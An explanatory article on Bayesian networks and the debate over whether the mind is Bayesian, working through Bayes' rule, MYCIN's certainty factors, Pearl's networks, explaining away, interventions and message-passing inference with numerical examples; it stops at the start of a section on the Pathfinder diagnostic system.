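# Bayesian networks and the debate over whether the mind is Bayesian

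## Degrees of belief, Bayes' rule and what a Bayesian mind would be

A Bayesian network is a graph of variables connected by arrows, in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing at it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed such networks in the 1980s, both as a tool for artificial intelligence and as a model of how people draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. They became one basis of Bayesian cognitive science, the research programme that explains perception, learning and reasoning as probabilistic inference. Critics argue that much everyday reasoning has little to do with probability. Part of the disagreement arises because writers use "Bayesian" for different claims about the mind, and telling those claims apart takes a little probability theory.

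### Degrees of belief

Bayesianism treats a probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident a reasoner is that something is true. It is named after Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century minister and mathematician whose essay on chance was published after he died in 1761. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, uses a coin to distinguish degrees of belief from objective chance. The coin is biased and lands heads 30% of the time, but Mary thinks it is fair, so her degree of belief in heads is 0.5 even though the objective chance is 0.3.

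Degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability. A hypothesis that is true in every possible case gets 1, and when two hypotheses cannot both be true, the belief that one or the other is true must equal the sum of the separate beliefs. Suppose Mary gives 0.5 to Seabiscuit winning a race and 0.3 to War Admiral winning it, but 0.9 to one of the two winning. She should then be willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if either horse wins, and to sell a dollar ticket on each horse separately, for 50 cents and 30 cents. If she makes all three trades, she loses ten cents whatever the result, because the payouts cancel. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who gave the framework its modern form, based the case for the rules on sure losses like this one. Some theorists doubt that exposure to a sure loss always shows irrationality. The argument is about how people ought to reason,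 as Bayesian theory originally was. In the 1950s, psychologists first tried using the theory to describe how people actually think.

### Bayes' rule and a worked case

The conditional probability P(A | B), which one reads as "the probability of A given B", is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of B:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, works through a case from breast cancer screening. One woman in a hundred has the disease. A woman who has it tests positive with probability 90%, and a woman who does not have it tests positive with probability 9%. Now a woman tests positive. How probable is it that she has cancer? For 1,000 women, the expected counts are these:

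| | Positive test | Negative test | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No cancer | 89 | 901 | 990 |
| All | 98 | 902 | 1,000 |

Dividing the four inner counts by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, which lists the probability of every combination of values of all the variables. Here the probabilities are 0.009, 0.001, 0.089 and 0.901, which add up to 1. Any probability involving cancer and the test result can be calculated from this list. If the result is positive, only the first column is relevant. It contains 98 women, 9 of whom have cancer, so the probability of cancer is 9/98, or 9.2%.

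Bayes' rule gives the same figure directly from the three percentages. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the belief in the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(H | E) is the posterior, the belief after the evidence. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, because the probability that H and E both hold equals both P(H) × P(E | H) and P(E) × P(H | E). In the screening case the prior is 0.01 and the likelihood is 0.9, so the numerator is 0.009. The denominator, P(E), is the sum of 0.009 for women with cancer who test positive and 0.99 × 0.09 = 0.0891 for women without cancer who test positive. Dividing 0.009 by 0.0981 gives a posterior of 0.092.

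Odds make it easier to see why the answer is so low. Before the test, the odds that the woman has cancer are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable with the disease as without it, so the odds rise tenfold, but they started so small that they reach only 10 to 99. When Gigerenzer put the question to 160 gynaecologists at the start of a training session, 60% answered that the chance was between 80% and 90%, which is close to the likelihood but far from the posterior.

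The rule also works with more than two hypotheses, and a reasoner can often apply it roughly, without exact numbers. The entry on Bayesian models of cognition in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of someone who looks out of the window in summer and sees grey clouds. The day may turn out sunny, it may rain, or there may be a forest fire nearby. Sunny days are the most common and fires the rarest. Grey clouds are improbable on a sunny day and about equally probable with rain or a fire. Rain is the most probable explanation because it is reasonably common and reasonably likely to bring grey clouds. The three possibilities make up the hypothesis space, the set of answers among which the reasoner divides belief. An answer missing from that set cannot gain any belief, whatever the evidence.

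Strictly, Bayes' formula relates beliefs that a person holds at a single moment. A further norm, conditionalization, requires her to adopt P(H | E) as her new belief in H once she learns E. Rescorla points out in *Bayesian Models of the Mind* that someone could satisfy the formula at every moment and still violate the norm, and that scientists use "Bayes' rule" for either one or for a blend of the two.

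### Symbols, statistics and levels of explanation

Symbolic AI, which dominated the field from the 1950s to the late 1980s, represents knowledge as explicit concepts and rules, such as "if x is a cat, x is an animal". Anyone can read such a rule, correct it, or combine it with others to draw a conclusion about a new cat. But people usually have to supply the rules, and rules with exceptions are awkward to state. Statistical AI estimates numbers from data. It handles noise and partial evidence well, but people often cannot tell from the numbers what the system has learned.

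A Bayesian network combines symbolic variables and arrows with numerical conditional probabilities that one can estimate from data. This combination appealed to psychologists because they had long disagreed about structure and learning. Researchers who believed in structured knowledge, such as grammars, tended to argue that strong innate constraints must guide its learning, while many who stressed learning argued against such structures. If the hypotheses in Bayes' rule are grammars or causal graphs, one can work out which structure a learner ought to infer from given data.

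We can work out what a learner ought to infer without knowing how it makes the inference. The vision scientist David Marr assigned these two questions to separate levels. The computational level concerns what problem a system solves and what answer is right, and the algorithmic level concerns the steps by which it reaches an answer. A third level concerns the physical machinery, such as neurons. In an example from Xue and Rahnev's *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, recognising a spoken word is a goal at the computational level, and the way a listener weights and combines features of the sound belongs to the algorithmic level.

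Different algorithms can give the same Bayesian answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. A listener hears a blurred word that is either "bear" or "pear". The sound fits "pear" twice as well, but "bear" has turned up four times as often in the past. By Bayes' rule, the prior odds of 4 to 1 for "bear" are halved by the likelihood, giving 2 to 1. One algorithm stores those quantities and multiplies them. Another keeps memories of past words, say 40 of "bear" and 10 of "pear", activates each according to its similarity to the new sound, and compares the totals. Each "pear" memory gets twice the activation, so the totals are 40 and 20, also 2 to 1. The second algorithm contains no prior or likelihood, but the number of memories has the same effect as the prior, and similarity has the same effect as the likelihood. Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their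 Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, cite a result that memory models of this kind can approximate certain classes of Bayesian model.

### Three claims about the mind

"The mind is Bayesian" can mean that people's judgments come close to what Bayes' rule would yield from some prior and likelihood. It can mean that the mind itself holds a prior and a likelihood and combines them using the rule. Or it can mean that the mind stores its knowledge as a Bayesian network. Evidence for one of these claims often gives little or no support to the others.

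A system can behave as Bayes' rule prescribes without calculating with it. The memory-based listener does this, and so would a look-up table that stored the right response to every input. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, tested a language model trained on an ideal Bayesian assistant's flight recommendations. The model matched the assistant 84% of the time, but its choices depended only partly on the beliefs they could decode from its internal states. The philosopher Ned Block uses pea plants to make a related point about rational choice. Experimenters divided each plant's roots between two pots with the same average nutrient level, constant in one pot and variable in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low.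 A rational gambler with a suitable scale of values would make the same choices, but a pea plant has no nervous system in which to represent the odds.

Rescorla accepts that a system can simulate Bayesian inference but finds the plants a poor parallel to perception. Vision scientists have specified priors and likelihoods that accurately predict illusions of motion in quantitative terms, and nobody has done this for root growth. Rescorla takes that explanatory success as a reason to believe that the priors are real, just as the success of physics is a reason to believe in subatomic particles. People's responses also shift when their surroundings change. In one navigation study, participants' estimates of distance drifted towards the average of the distances they had recently covered, with almost no feedback. A prior that tracks experience would explain the drift, but a fixed table would not,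 and neither would training by reward, since there was no reward. Block answers that whatever imitates a prior might also imitate a change of prior. That is possible, but Rescorla is right that the objection has little force until someone builds the alternative and shows that it predicts as well.

Writers also disagree about what counts as calculating with Bayes' rule. Xue and Rahnev require an explicit application of the rule. If a person must say whether a briefly flashed stimulus belongs to category A or category B, a mind that computes posterior probabilities for A and B meets their criterion. A mind that compares the strength of the sensory signal with a threshold does not, even if it always gives the same answer. Some models that estimate probabilities by sampling, using a limited number of imagined or remembered cases, also fail the criterion. Rescorla, by contrast, treats sampling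 as one way a brain could really hold degrees of belief. The broader reading is more plausible, since exact calculation is infeasible for most realistic problems, but it is also harder to refute.

A mind could apply Bayes' rule correctly and still be badly wrong because it started from the wrong prior. A doctor who started from a prior of 50% for breast cancer would calculate correctly and arrive at 91%, close to what most of the gynaecologists said. So the claim about behaviour has little content until the modeller says which prior people are supposed to have and why. Much of the argument over how to test the claim begins with that choice.

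Bayes' rule can be applied without a network. For example, the four numbers in the screening table are enough. In psychological models the hypotheses may be logical rules or grammars. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) discusses networks as a format for what people know about other minds but favors probabilistic programs, which are computer programs with chance steps. A program can represent someone thinking about what someone else thinks about her, and so on, more naturally than a network can. Both formats allow Bayesian inference, but a person might also store causes and effects as a network and reason by following the strongest arrow, without combining any probabilities.

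Bayesians disagree about what they are claiming. Bowers and Davis (2012), in *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, contrast "theoretical" Bayesians, who think that the mind performs or approximates Bayesian computations, with "methodological" Bayesians, who use the models as statistical tools for explaining behaviour. Griffiths and colleagues place most modellers in the methodological group and suspect that strict theoretical Bayesians may not exist. Kucuk, Kelestemur and Tanrikulu (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Stance Detection in Scientific Discourse*, had three language models rate 6,858 passages from 210 articles on a scale from 0 (the Bayesian model is only a mathematical tool) to 100 (it describes a real mechanism). About 68% of the passages fell between 11 and 27, which supports the methodological reading. But 59.5% of the articles had passages in four or more of the scale's seven bands, so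 many papers shift between claims. Articles on perception and movement averaged 39.2, compared with 30.4 for articles on higher cognition. The researchers checked the ratings against only one expert's judgments, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

The engineering success of Bayesian networks shows that a machine can hold uncertain knowledge in a graph and draw sound conclusions from it, but it does not settle whether the mind works like this. Engineers chose the format because it gives good answers, and they did not need to ask whether people give the same answers or reach them in the same way. If engineering success were a guide to the mind, artificial neural networks, which now dominate AI, would be the better candidate for how it works. A neural network that handles uncertain evidence well is probably approximating Bayesian inference, but its design contains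 no graph of the kind Pearl proposed.

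## How a Bayesian network stores knowledge

Bayesian networks replaced an older format for storing uncertain knowledge, which gave wrong answers even in simple situations. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many AI researchers were building expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying if-then rules that programmers got by interviewing the specialist. MYCIN, a Stanford system for diagnosing meningitis and blood infections, eventually had about 500 rules.

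### Rules with certainty numbers

The doctors who supplied MYCIN's rules often used phrases like "lends credence to" instead of saying that a finding proved a diagnosis, as the project team recalled in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* (1984), so each rule needed a measure of its strength. The team chose certainty factors over probability, the obvious candidate, because the Bayesian diagnosis programs of the time assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that the symptoms were independent of each other given the disease. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how far E raises or lowers belief in H in a rule "if E, then H". Because it measures a change in belief, a factor of 0.9 does not mean that H has a probability of 90%.

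*The Certainty-Factor Model*, an article from the early 1990s by the computer scientist David Heckerman, illustrates the arithmetic with a story about a Mr Holmes. Holmes's neighbour Dr Watson, a known practical joker, phones to say that the burglar alarm at Holmes's house is ringing. Mrs Gibbons, who is more reliable, reports the same. The system has rules from Watson's call to the alarm (certainty factor 0.5), from Gibbons's call to the alarm (0.9) and from the alarm to a burglary (0.99). Two positive factors a and b for the same conclusion combine as a + b − ab, so the calls together support the alarm with 0.5 + 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.95. Factors along a chain of rules multiply, so the factor for a burglary is 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94.

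Now Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off the alarm, and the radio reports an earthquake. The report should make a burglary less likely, since an earthquake would account for the alarm. Holmes would naturally add a rule from the newscast to an earthquake (0.9998) and a rule from an earthquake to the alarm (0.95). But with these rules, the newscast alone supports burglary with 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.94, as strongly as both phone calls together.

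The mistake comes from chaining a rule that runs from cause to effect (earthquake to alarm) with one that runs from effect to cause (alarm to burglary). A phone call about the alarm should raise belief in anything that could have set it off, but an earthquake that would explain the alarm should not raise belief in a burglary. A rule that raises belief in a burglary whenever belief in the alarm goes up treats the two cases alike. Adding a rule by which an earthquake lowers belief in a burglary would not help, because if nobody has phoned, news of an earthquake should leave that belief unchanged. The system would need a separate rule for every combination of observations, and Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) point out in *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of clues.

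Logical rules do not have this trouble. If two lines are parallel, they never meet, no matter how we learned that they are parallel or what else we know. An uncertain rule summarises unlisted exceptions, and other facts can make those exceptions more or less likely. Certainty factors also count the same evidence several times. In another of Heckerman's examples, radio, television and newspapers all report that thousands died at Chernobyl, but the three reports come from a single phone interview. If each report had a factor of 0.5, the three would combine to 0.875, as if they were independent.

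It is less clear how much this harmed MYCIN. In 1979 the team reran ten meningitis cases after rounding the factors to coarser scales. With only five intervals between 0 and 1, the program listed different organisms in three cases but recommended the same treatment as before in all ten. This was partly because one drug often works against several organisms and partly because MYCIN's chains of rules were short. The experiment changed the numbers but not the method of combining them, so it does not show that the method was sound. It does suggest that the exact numbers mattered less than which findings the doctors had linked to which diagnoses.

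### From a model of reading to a network

Looking back in *Engines of Evidence*, Pearl (2016) complains that the builders of rule systems "modeled the experts instead of modeling the disease". Pearl's alternative grew out of the psychology of reading. *Questions and Answers*, by Nilsson, quotes Pearl's account of a 1976 paper in which the psychologist David Rumelhart argued that readers combine bottom-up inference from the marks on the page with top-down inference from what they expect the text to mean. If a coffee stain hides half a word, the rest of the sentence helps the reader identify the word, and the visible half can correct a wrong idea of what the sentence is about.

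Neither certainty factors nor PROSPECTOR, an expert system for mineral exploration, could properly combine reasoning from hypothesis to evidence with reasoning from evidence to hypothesis. Bayes' rule does this by using the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis, to calculate the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Many AI researchers nevertheless believed that a workable program had to break some of the rules of probability, which Pearl (1982) called a myth in *Reverend Bayes on Inference Engines*. The method in that paper covered only trees, where no variable has more than one parent. Pearl (1985) presented the more general format in *Bayesian Networks* at a cognitive science conference.

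*Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks* (Pearl, 1986) gives the fullest early argument that people might store knowledge as Bayesian networks. A joint distribution over n yes-or-no propositions has 2ⁿ entries, far too many for a mind or a computer to hold once n is large. Pearl thought that human judgment pointed to a different kind of storage. People quickly and reliably estimate how likely a patient with a given disease is to develop a certain complication, but they hesitate over the probability that many propositions are all true together. If they stored a joint distribution, the probability of a long conjunction would be easy to give, since it would be a single entry in the table.

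Pearl also observed that people who are reluctant to put a number on P(A | B) can usually say at once whether learning B would change their belief in A, and whether B would still matter if they already knew C. He concluded that dependence is more basic to human reasoning than numerical probability. Since "A affects C only through B" is easy to draw as a path through B, the underlying structure of knowledge could be a graph.

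These are informal observations, not experimental results, though the gynaecologists in Gigerenzer's training session fit them. They presumably knew that a positive test bears on cancer, but most gave a probability that was far off. The inference that people store a graph is weaker, because they may not store knowledge in the form they find easy to report. Someone might judge that B is irrelevant to A by imagining how the two things work, without having a stored graph.

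### A network with all its numbers

Suppose that either rain or a garden sprinkler can wet a pavement, and that a wet pavement is often slippery. Pearl and Russell (2000), in *Bayesian Networks*, use a version of this example that also includes the season. Without the season, the graph is:

Rain → Wet ← Sprinkler
Wet → Slippery

Each variable is either true or false. Rain and Sprinkler are the parents of Wet, and Wet is the parent of Slippery. No arrow connects Rain and Sprinkler, so in this network whether the sprinkler runs does not depend on the weather, perhaps because it is on a timer. The arrows cannot form a loop, because a variable's probabilities would then depend, through the others, on the variable itself.

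Each variable needs probabilities conditional on its parents. Rain and Sprinkler have no parents, so each needs only one number, here an invented 0.2 for rain and 0.3 for the sprinkler. Slippery needs two, 0.7 if the pavement is wet and 0.05 if it is dry. Wet has two parents and needs four, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler.

The four can come from a noisy-OR, a rule by which each cause present can independently produce the effect with its own strength. Rain wets the pavement with strength 0.9, the sprinkler with strength 0.8, and there is a background rate of 0.1 for everything else, such as a spilt bucket. The pavement stays dry only if every cause that is present fails, so the probabilities of failure multiply:

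| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability of staying dry | Probability of being wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| yes | no | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.91 |
| no | yes | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.82 |
| yes | yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018 | 0.982 |

With two possible causes, a noisy-OR needs three numbers instead of the four in a full table, but with ten it needs 11 instead of 1,024. It needs fewer because it assumes that causes combine in a particular way, and this assumption fails where one thing merely enables another, as oxygen enables a match to start a fire. The assumption seems to work well for medical diagnosis. Heckerman's *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* compared three models on 20 difficult published cases, often of patients with several disorders. The noisy-OR model came closest to the gold standard, ahead of a model equivalent to the way certainty factors combine evidence for the same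 conclusion.

The network's numbers determine the whole joint distribution:

P(Rain, Sprinkler, Wet, Slippery) = P(Rain) × P(Sprinkler) × P(Wet | Rain, Sprinkler) × P(Slippery | Wet)

The probability that it rains, the sprinkler is off, and the pavement is wet and slippery is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.91 × 0.7, or 0.089. The same formula gives the other 15 entries. A more general formula, which holds for any four variables, conditions each factor on all the variables before it, so the second factor would be P(Sprinkler | Rain) and the last would be P(Slippery | Rain, Sprinkler, Wet). The network assumes that the conditions that are not parents can be dropped.

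The network uses 1 + 1 + 4 + 2 = 8 numbers. Specifying the joint distribution directly takes 15, since its 16 entries add up to 1. The gap widens quickly as variables are added. With 30 yes-or-no variables and at most three parents each, a network needs at most 30 × 8 = 240 numbers, while the full distribution needs 1,073,741,823.

A set of conditional probabilities chosen without such a graph may be inconsistent. Charniak (1991), in *Bayesian Networks without Tears*, gives the example P(A | B) = 0.7, P(B | A) = 0.3 and P(B) = 0.5. Each value is plausible on its own, but together they require P(A) to be about 1.17, which is impossible. PROSPECTOR needed special techniques to handle such inconsistencies. They cannot arise in a Bayesian network, because exactly one joint distribution fits whatever numbers a person assigns to each variable given its parents, provided that the probabilities for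 each variable add up to 1.

The number of probabilities a network needs depends on where its arrows go. Anyone can build a correct network by taking the variables in any order and drawing arrows to each one from the earlier variables it directly depends on. But if the order is Slippery, Rain, Sprinkler, Wet, every variable depends on all the earlier ones, and the network needs 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 numbers, as many as the full table. People still tend to agree about what directly affects what, which Pearl attributes to their ordering events by cause and effect.

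Causal order also yields probabilities that hold across populations. Heckerman reports that doctors prefer to estimate the probability of a symptom given a disease, and the breast cancer example shows why this is sensible. The test detects 90% of cancers however common cancer is, but if the disease were twice as common, the probability of cancer after a positive result would rise from 9.2% to 17%. A network therefore needs only a new prior for each population, while a rule from test result to disease would need a new estimate of that probability.

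### What the missing arrows mean

A missing arrow represents an independence assumption. The general rule is the Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A variable's descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows forward. Whether the condition makes two variables independent depends on how the arrows meet at the variables between them.

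In a chain such as Rain → Wet → Slippery, information passes from one end to the other until someone learns the value of the middle variable. Learning that it rained raises the probability of a slippery pavement from 0.34 to 0.66. But if someone already knows the pavement is wet, the probability is 0.7 whether or not it rained.

When two arrows leave the same variable, its effects are related until someone learns its value. Charniak describes coming home in the evening and wondering whether the family is out. If they are, an outdoor light is often on and the dog is usually in the yard. With Charniak's numbers, seeing the light raises the probability that the dog is in the yard from 0.40 to 0.71, although the light has no effect on the dog. If Charniak already knows that the family is out, the probability is 0.90 with or without the light. The Chernobyl reports are also strongly related through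 a common source, but given what the phone interview contained, one report carries no information about the others.

The pattern reverses where two arrows point into the same variable. Rain and Sprinkler are independent until someone learns that the pavement is wet. They then become dependent, which makes explaining away possible. Learning only that the pavement is slippery also makes them dependent, because slipperiness is evidence of wetness.

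The certainty factors failed at this point. By chaining from earthquake through alarm to burglary, the system treated the two causes as related before Holmes knew about the alarm and independent afterward, when the reverse is true. A network for the same story has arrows from burglary and earthquake to the alarm, from the alarm to each phone call, and from the earthquake to the newscast. With Heckerman's probabilities, the two calls raise the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to 0.16%, and the newscast lowers it to 0.06%. If nobody had phoned, the newscast would have left it at 0.01%. The network gives these results without a separate rule for each combination of evidence.

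### Seeing and doing

So far the arrows have expressed only dependence, and for that purpose their direction is partly a matter of choice. Pearl and Russell note that Fire → Smoke and Smoke → Fire can represent the same joint distributions. The direction matters when the network is used to predict the effects of an action. Making smoke with a smoke machine does not start a fire, and only the network with the arrow from fire to smoke predicts this.

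Suppose a neighbour sees that the pavement is wet. The probability that it is raining and the pavement is wet is 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.982 = 0.186. The probability that the pavement is wet for any reason is 0.439. Dividing the first probability by the second gives 0.42, so the neighbour's belief in rain should rise from 0.20 to 0.42.

Now suppose that she wets the pavement herself with a hose. This is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside instead of observing its value. To represent it, one deletes the arrows into Wet, fixes Wet as true and leaves everything else alone:

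P(Rain, Sprinkler, Slippery) = P(Rain) × P(Sprinkler) × P(Slippery | Wet = true)

Her belief in rain stays at 0.20 because she knows the pavement is wet for a reason unrelated to the weather. The arrow from Wet to Slippery remains, so the pavement is slippery with probability 0.7, as it was when she only saw that it was wet. Here, making the pavement wet and seeing that it is wet have the same implications for its effects but different implications for its causes.

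An intervention is easy to represent because each variable's table describes a separate mechanism, and people can change one mechanism without changing the rest. Pearl (1997), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Bayesian Networks*, considers a householder who decides to turn the sprinkler off whenever it rains. Representing this policy requires adding an arrow from Rain to Sprinkler and revising the sprinkler's probabilities, while the tables for wet and slippery pavement stay the same. If the joint distribution were stored as a single table, nothing in it would show which entries the new policy would change.

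### Symbols, numbers and what the format leaves out

The named variables, their possible values and the arrows are the symbolic part of a Bayesian network, and the conditional probabilities are the statistical part. Heckerman and Horvitz describe the two as levels, with the graph above and the probabilities below. The independences in the graph hold whatever the probabilities are. If the chance of slipperiness on a wet pavement were 0.6 instead of 0.7, knowing that the pavement was wet would still make rain irrelevant to whether it was slippery. Pearl saw this as an advantage for modelling human knowledge, because a person could have the structure right and the numbers only roughly right.

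A noisy-OR includes both structure and numbers. It assumes that causes act independently, which one can state in words, and its strengths, 0.9 and 0.8, are estimates. The graph is still symbolic when an algorithm infers its arrows from data instead of a person drawing them by hand. An arrow specifies less than a logical rule does. An arrow from Rain to Wet means only that Wet may depend on Rain, and the numbers determine whether rain makes a pavement wetter or drier.

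Pearl and Russell stress that the arrows stand for connections in the world, unlike the links in a rule system, which represent steps of reasoning. One can therefore use the same network to predict a slippery pavement from rain or to infer rain from a slippery pavement.

Bayesian networks are seriously limited because they are what Pearl and Russell call purely propositional. Each variable stands for a particular fact, such as whether this pavement is wet, so a network cannot express the generalisation that rain wets every uncovered pavement. For a street with 50 houses, someone would have to write 50 separate Wet variables and copy the same numbers into each. Representing who is friends with whom among 50 residents takes a variable for each pair, 1,225 in all, and nothing in the network marks them as instances of one relation. The set of variables is also fixed in advance, so when a new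 house goes up, somebody has to extend the network by hand. People manage all this without effort. Someone who has never visited a street knows at once that rain would wet its pavements.

Pearl, who invented Bayesian networks, and Russell suggest that the mind assembles small networks as it needs them, from a permanent store of general knowledge about things like rain, pavements and slipping. When someone slips, the mind would build a network about that pavement to help explain the fall, and need not keep it afterwards. The permanent store would have to express relations and generalisations as well as uncertainty, which richer formats such as probabilistic programs can do but a Bayesian network cannot. Pearl and Russell knew of no complete cognitive architecture that worked this way. If they are right, people build Bayesian networks while thinking about particular cases, and the claim that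 the mind stores its knowledge as a Bayesian network is too strong.

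## How a network updates its beliefs, and what that costs

In the rain network, learning that the pavement is wet raises belief in rain from 0.20 to 0.42. That belief changes again if the neighbour then looks at the sprinkler.

### Explaining away

Suppose the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is running. The probability of both together with rain is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.982 = 0.059, and the probability of both without rain is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.82 = 0.197. The probability of rain is therefore 0.059 / (0.059 + 0.197) = 0.23. If the sprinkler is off, the two numbers are 0.127 and 0.056, and the probability of rain is 0.69.

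| What the neighbour knows | Probability of rain |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 |
| Pavement wet | 0.42 |
| Pavement wet, sprinkler on | 0.23 |
| Pavement wet, sprinkler off | 0.69 |

The fall from 0.42 to 0.23 is an example of explaining away, in which belief in one cause of an observed effect drops when another cause turns out to be present. The sprinkler does not affect the weather, but it accounts for the wet pavement, so the wet pavement is no longer much evidence of rain. It is still some evidence, because the pavement is slightly more likely to be wet with both causes than with the sprinkler alone. If the sprinkler always wetted the pavement, belief in rain would return to exactly 0.20. Ruling out the sprinkler raises belief in rain, but not to 1, because the pavement is sometimes wet for other reasons.

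Pearl saw this as a common pattern in human reasoning. Someone who cannot walk straight may look drunk until we notice the blood on his shirt. A doctor who finds evidence for one disease considers the others less likely, although a patient can have two at once. Experiments are needed to test whether people lower their beliefs by the right amount.

### Passing messages

The calculations above add up entries of the joint distribution, which is impractical when the table has a billion entries instead of 16. Pearl wanted a method that never builds the full table. He also thought that a central program with access to the whole network was a poor model of a person, who has a small short-term memory and a narrow focus of attention. People read text and recognise scenes quickly, which suggests that many simple steps run in parallel. Pearl therefore gave each variable its own small processor, which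 exchanges messages only with its direct neighbours.

A message down an arrow contains the parent's probabilities, leaving out any evidence that came from the child receiving it. A message up an arrow contains, for each value of the parent, the probability of the evidence on the child's side. The first works like a prior and the second like a likelihood. The belief in each value of a variable is the support from its parents multiplied by the support from its children, rescaled so that the beliefs add up to 1.

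Suppose that someone slips, so that Slippery is true. Rain and Sprinkler have already sent Wet their priors, 0.2 and 0.3.

1. Slippery sends Wet the numbers 0.7 and 0.05, the probabilities of a slippery pavement if it is wet and if it is dry.
2. Wet combines the two priors with its own table, which gives 0.439 for wet and 0.561 for dry. It multiplies these by 0.7 and 0.05 to get 0.307 and 0.028. After rescaling, belief in a wet pavement is 0.92.
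3. Wet prepares a message for Rain. If it is raining, the pavement is wet with probability 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.982 = 0.932, so it is slippery with probability 0.932 × 0.7 + 0.068 × 0.05 = 0.656. If it is not raining, the same calculation gives 0.255. Wet sends these two numbers.
4. Rain multiplies them by its prior, getting 0.2 × 0.656 = 0.131 and 0.8 × 0.255 = 0.204. After rescaling, belief in rain is 0.39.
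5. Wet prepares a message for Sprinkler in the same way, using Rain's prior instead of Sprinkler's. The numbers are 0.604 and 0.220, and belief in the sprinkler rises from 0.30 to 0.54.

Rain and Sprinkler have no other neighbours, so the process stops. If all the processors work at once, the time it takes depends on the longest path through the network.

In Pearl's method, each message leaves out whatever its recipient contributed, so Rain does not send its new belief back to Wet. If it did, and the network treated 0.39 as a fresh prior for the same evidence, belief in rain would climb to 0.62, then to 0.81, and on towards certainty, all because of one slip. Some AI researchers expected this to happen in any system that reasoned both from cause to effect and from effect to cause. When only one path joins any two variables, evidence cannot return by another route, so one pass is enough.

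Now the neighbour sees the sprinkler running. Sprinkler's message to Wet changes from 0.3 and 0.7 to 1 and 0, Wet's message to Rain becomes 0.688 and 0.583, and belief in rain falls from 0.39 to 0.23. If nobody had slipped, there would have been no evidence at Slippery, so its message would have been 1 and 1, and so would Wet's message to Rain. Seeing the sprinkler would then have left belief in rain at 0.20.

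The stored probabilities stay fixed during updating, and each processor needs almost no working memory. Pearl suggested that this was a reasonable model of the neural networks involved in reading and visual recognition. His claim concerns the algorithmic level and is much stronger than the claim that people's judgments fit Bayes' rule. He supported it with general observations about speed and attention, not with experiments.

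### When there are several paths

The method fails when two variables are joined by more than one path. Suppose the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. In the rainy half of the year, the probability of rain is 0.35 and the probability that the sprinkler runs is 0.05. In the dry half, these probabilities are 0.05 and 0.55. The averages over the whole year are still 0.2 for rain and 0.3 for the sprinkler, so Wet receives the same messages as before. Multiplying them gives a probability of 0.06 that rain and the sprinkler coincide. The true probability is 0.0225, because people rarely water in the rainy season. The method therefore gives a probability of 0.439 for a wet pavement, when the correct value is 0.463.

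Evidence makes the problem worse. When someone slips, a message from Wet changes the belief at Rain, which changes the belief at Season and then at Sprinkler. Sprinkler then sends a message back to Wet, where it is counted as new evidence even though it comes from the same slip. Pearl warned that messages might circulate like this indefinitely without settling on the right values.

One remedy is to run the method twice, once assuming the rainy season and once assuming the dry season, and average the results, weighting each season by its probability given the evidence. Pearl compared this to the way people reason by cases. But the number of runs doubles with every yes-or-no variable one has to fix.

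Most software instead groups variables into clusters that form a tree, called a join tree or junction tree. To build it, the software links every pair of variables that share a child, drops the arrowheads, and adds links until every loop of more than three variables has a shortcut across it. Each set of variables that are all linked to each other becomes a cluster. For the rain network with seasons, the clusters are {Season, Rain, Sprinkler}, {Rain, Sprinkler, Wet} and {Wet, Slippery}, joined in a line. The message between the first two now has one number for each of the four combinations of rain and sprinkler, including the correct 0.0225. One pass of messages in each direction gives exact answers.

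Large clusters make this method slow. A cluster of ten yes-or-no variables has 1,024 combinations, as Charniak points out, and each further variable doubles that. The standard measure of cluster size is treewidth, which is one less than the number of variables in the largest cluster under the best grouping. In this example it is 2. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag note in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the time join trees take grows in proportion to the network's size if the treewidth is small, but exponentially with the treewidth.

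Random simulation avoids clusters. In each run, a program sets Rain to true with probability 20% and Sprinkler to true with probability 30%, then picks values for Wet and Slippery according to their tables. In 1,000 runs of the original network, the pavement is slippery in about 335, and it is raining in about 131 of those, which again gives 0.39. The program discards the other 665 runs because they contradict the evidence. If the evidence were a one-in-a-million event, it would discard nearly every run. Charniak notes that how well exact methods work depends on the network's shape, while how well simulation works depends on its probabilities.

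### Pathfinder

Pathfinder was a program that used a Bayesian network to diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. A pathologist examined a slice of tissue under a microscope and entered what she saw. The program then calculated the probability of each disease and suggested which features to look for next. It covered more than 60 diseases and more than 130 features.

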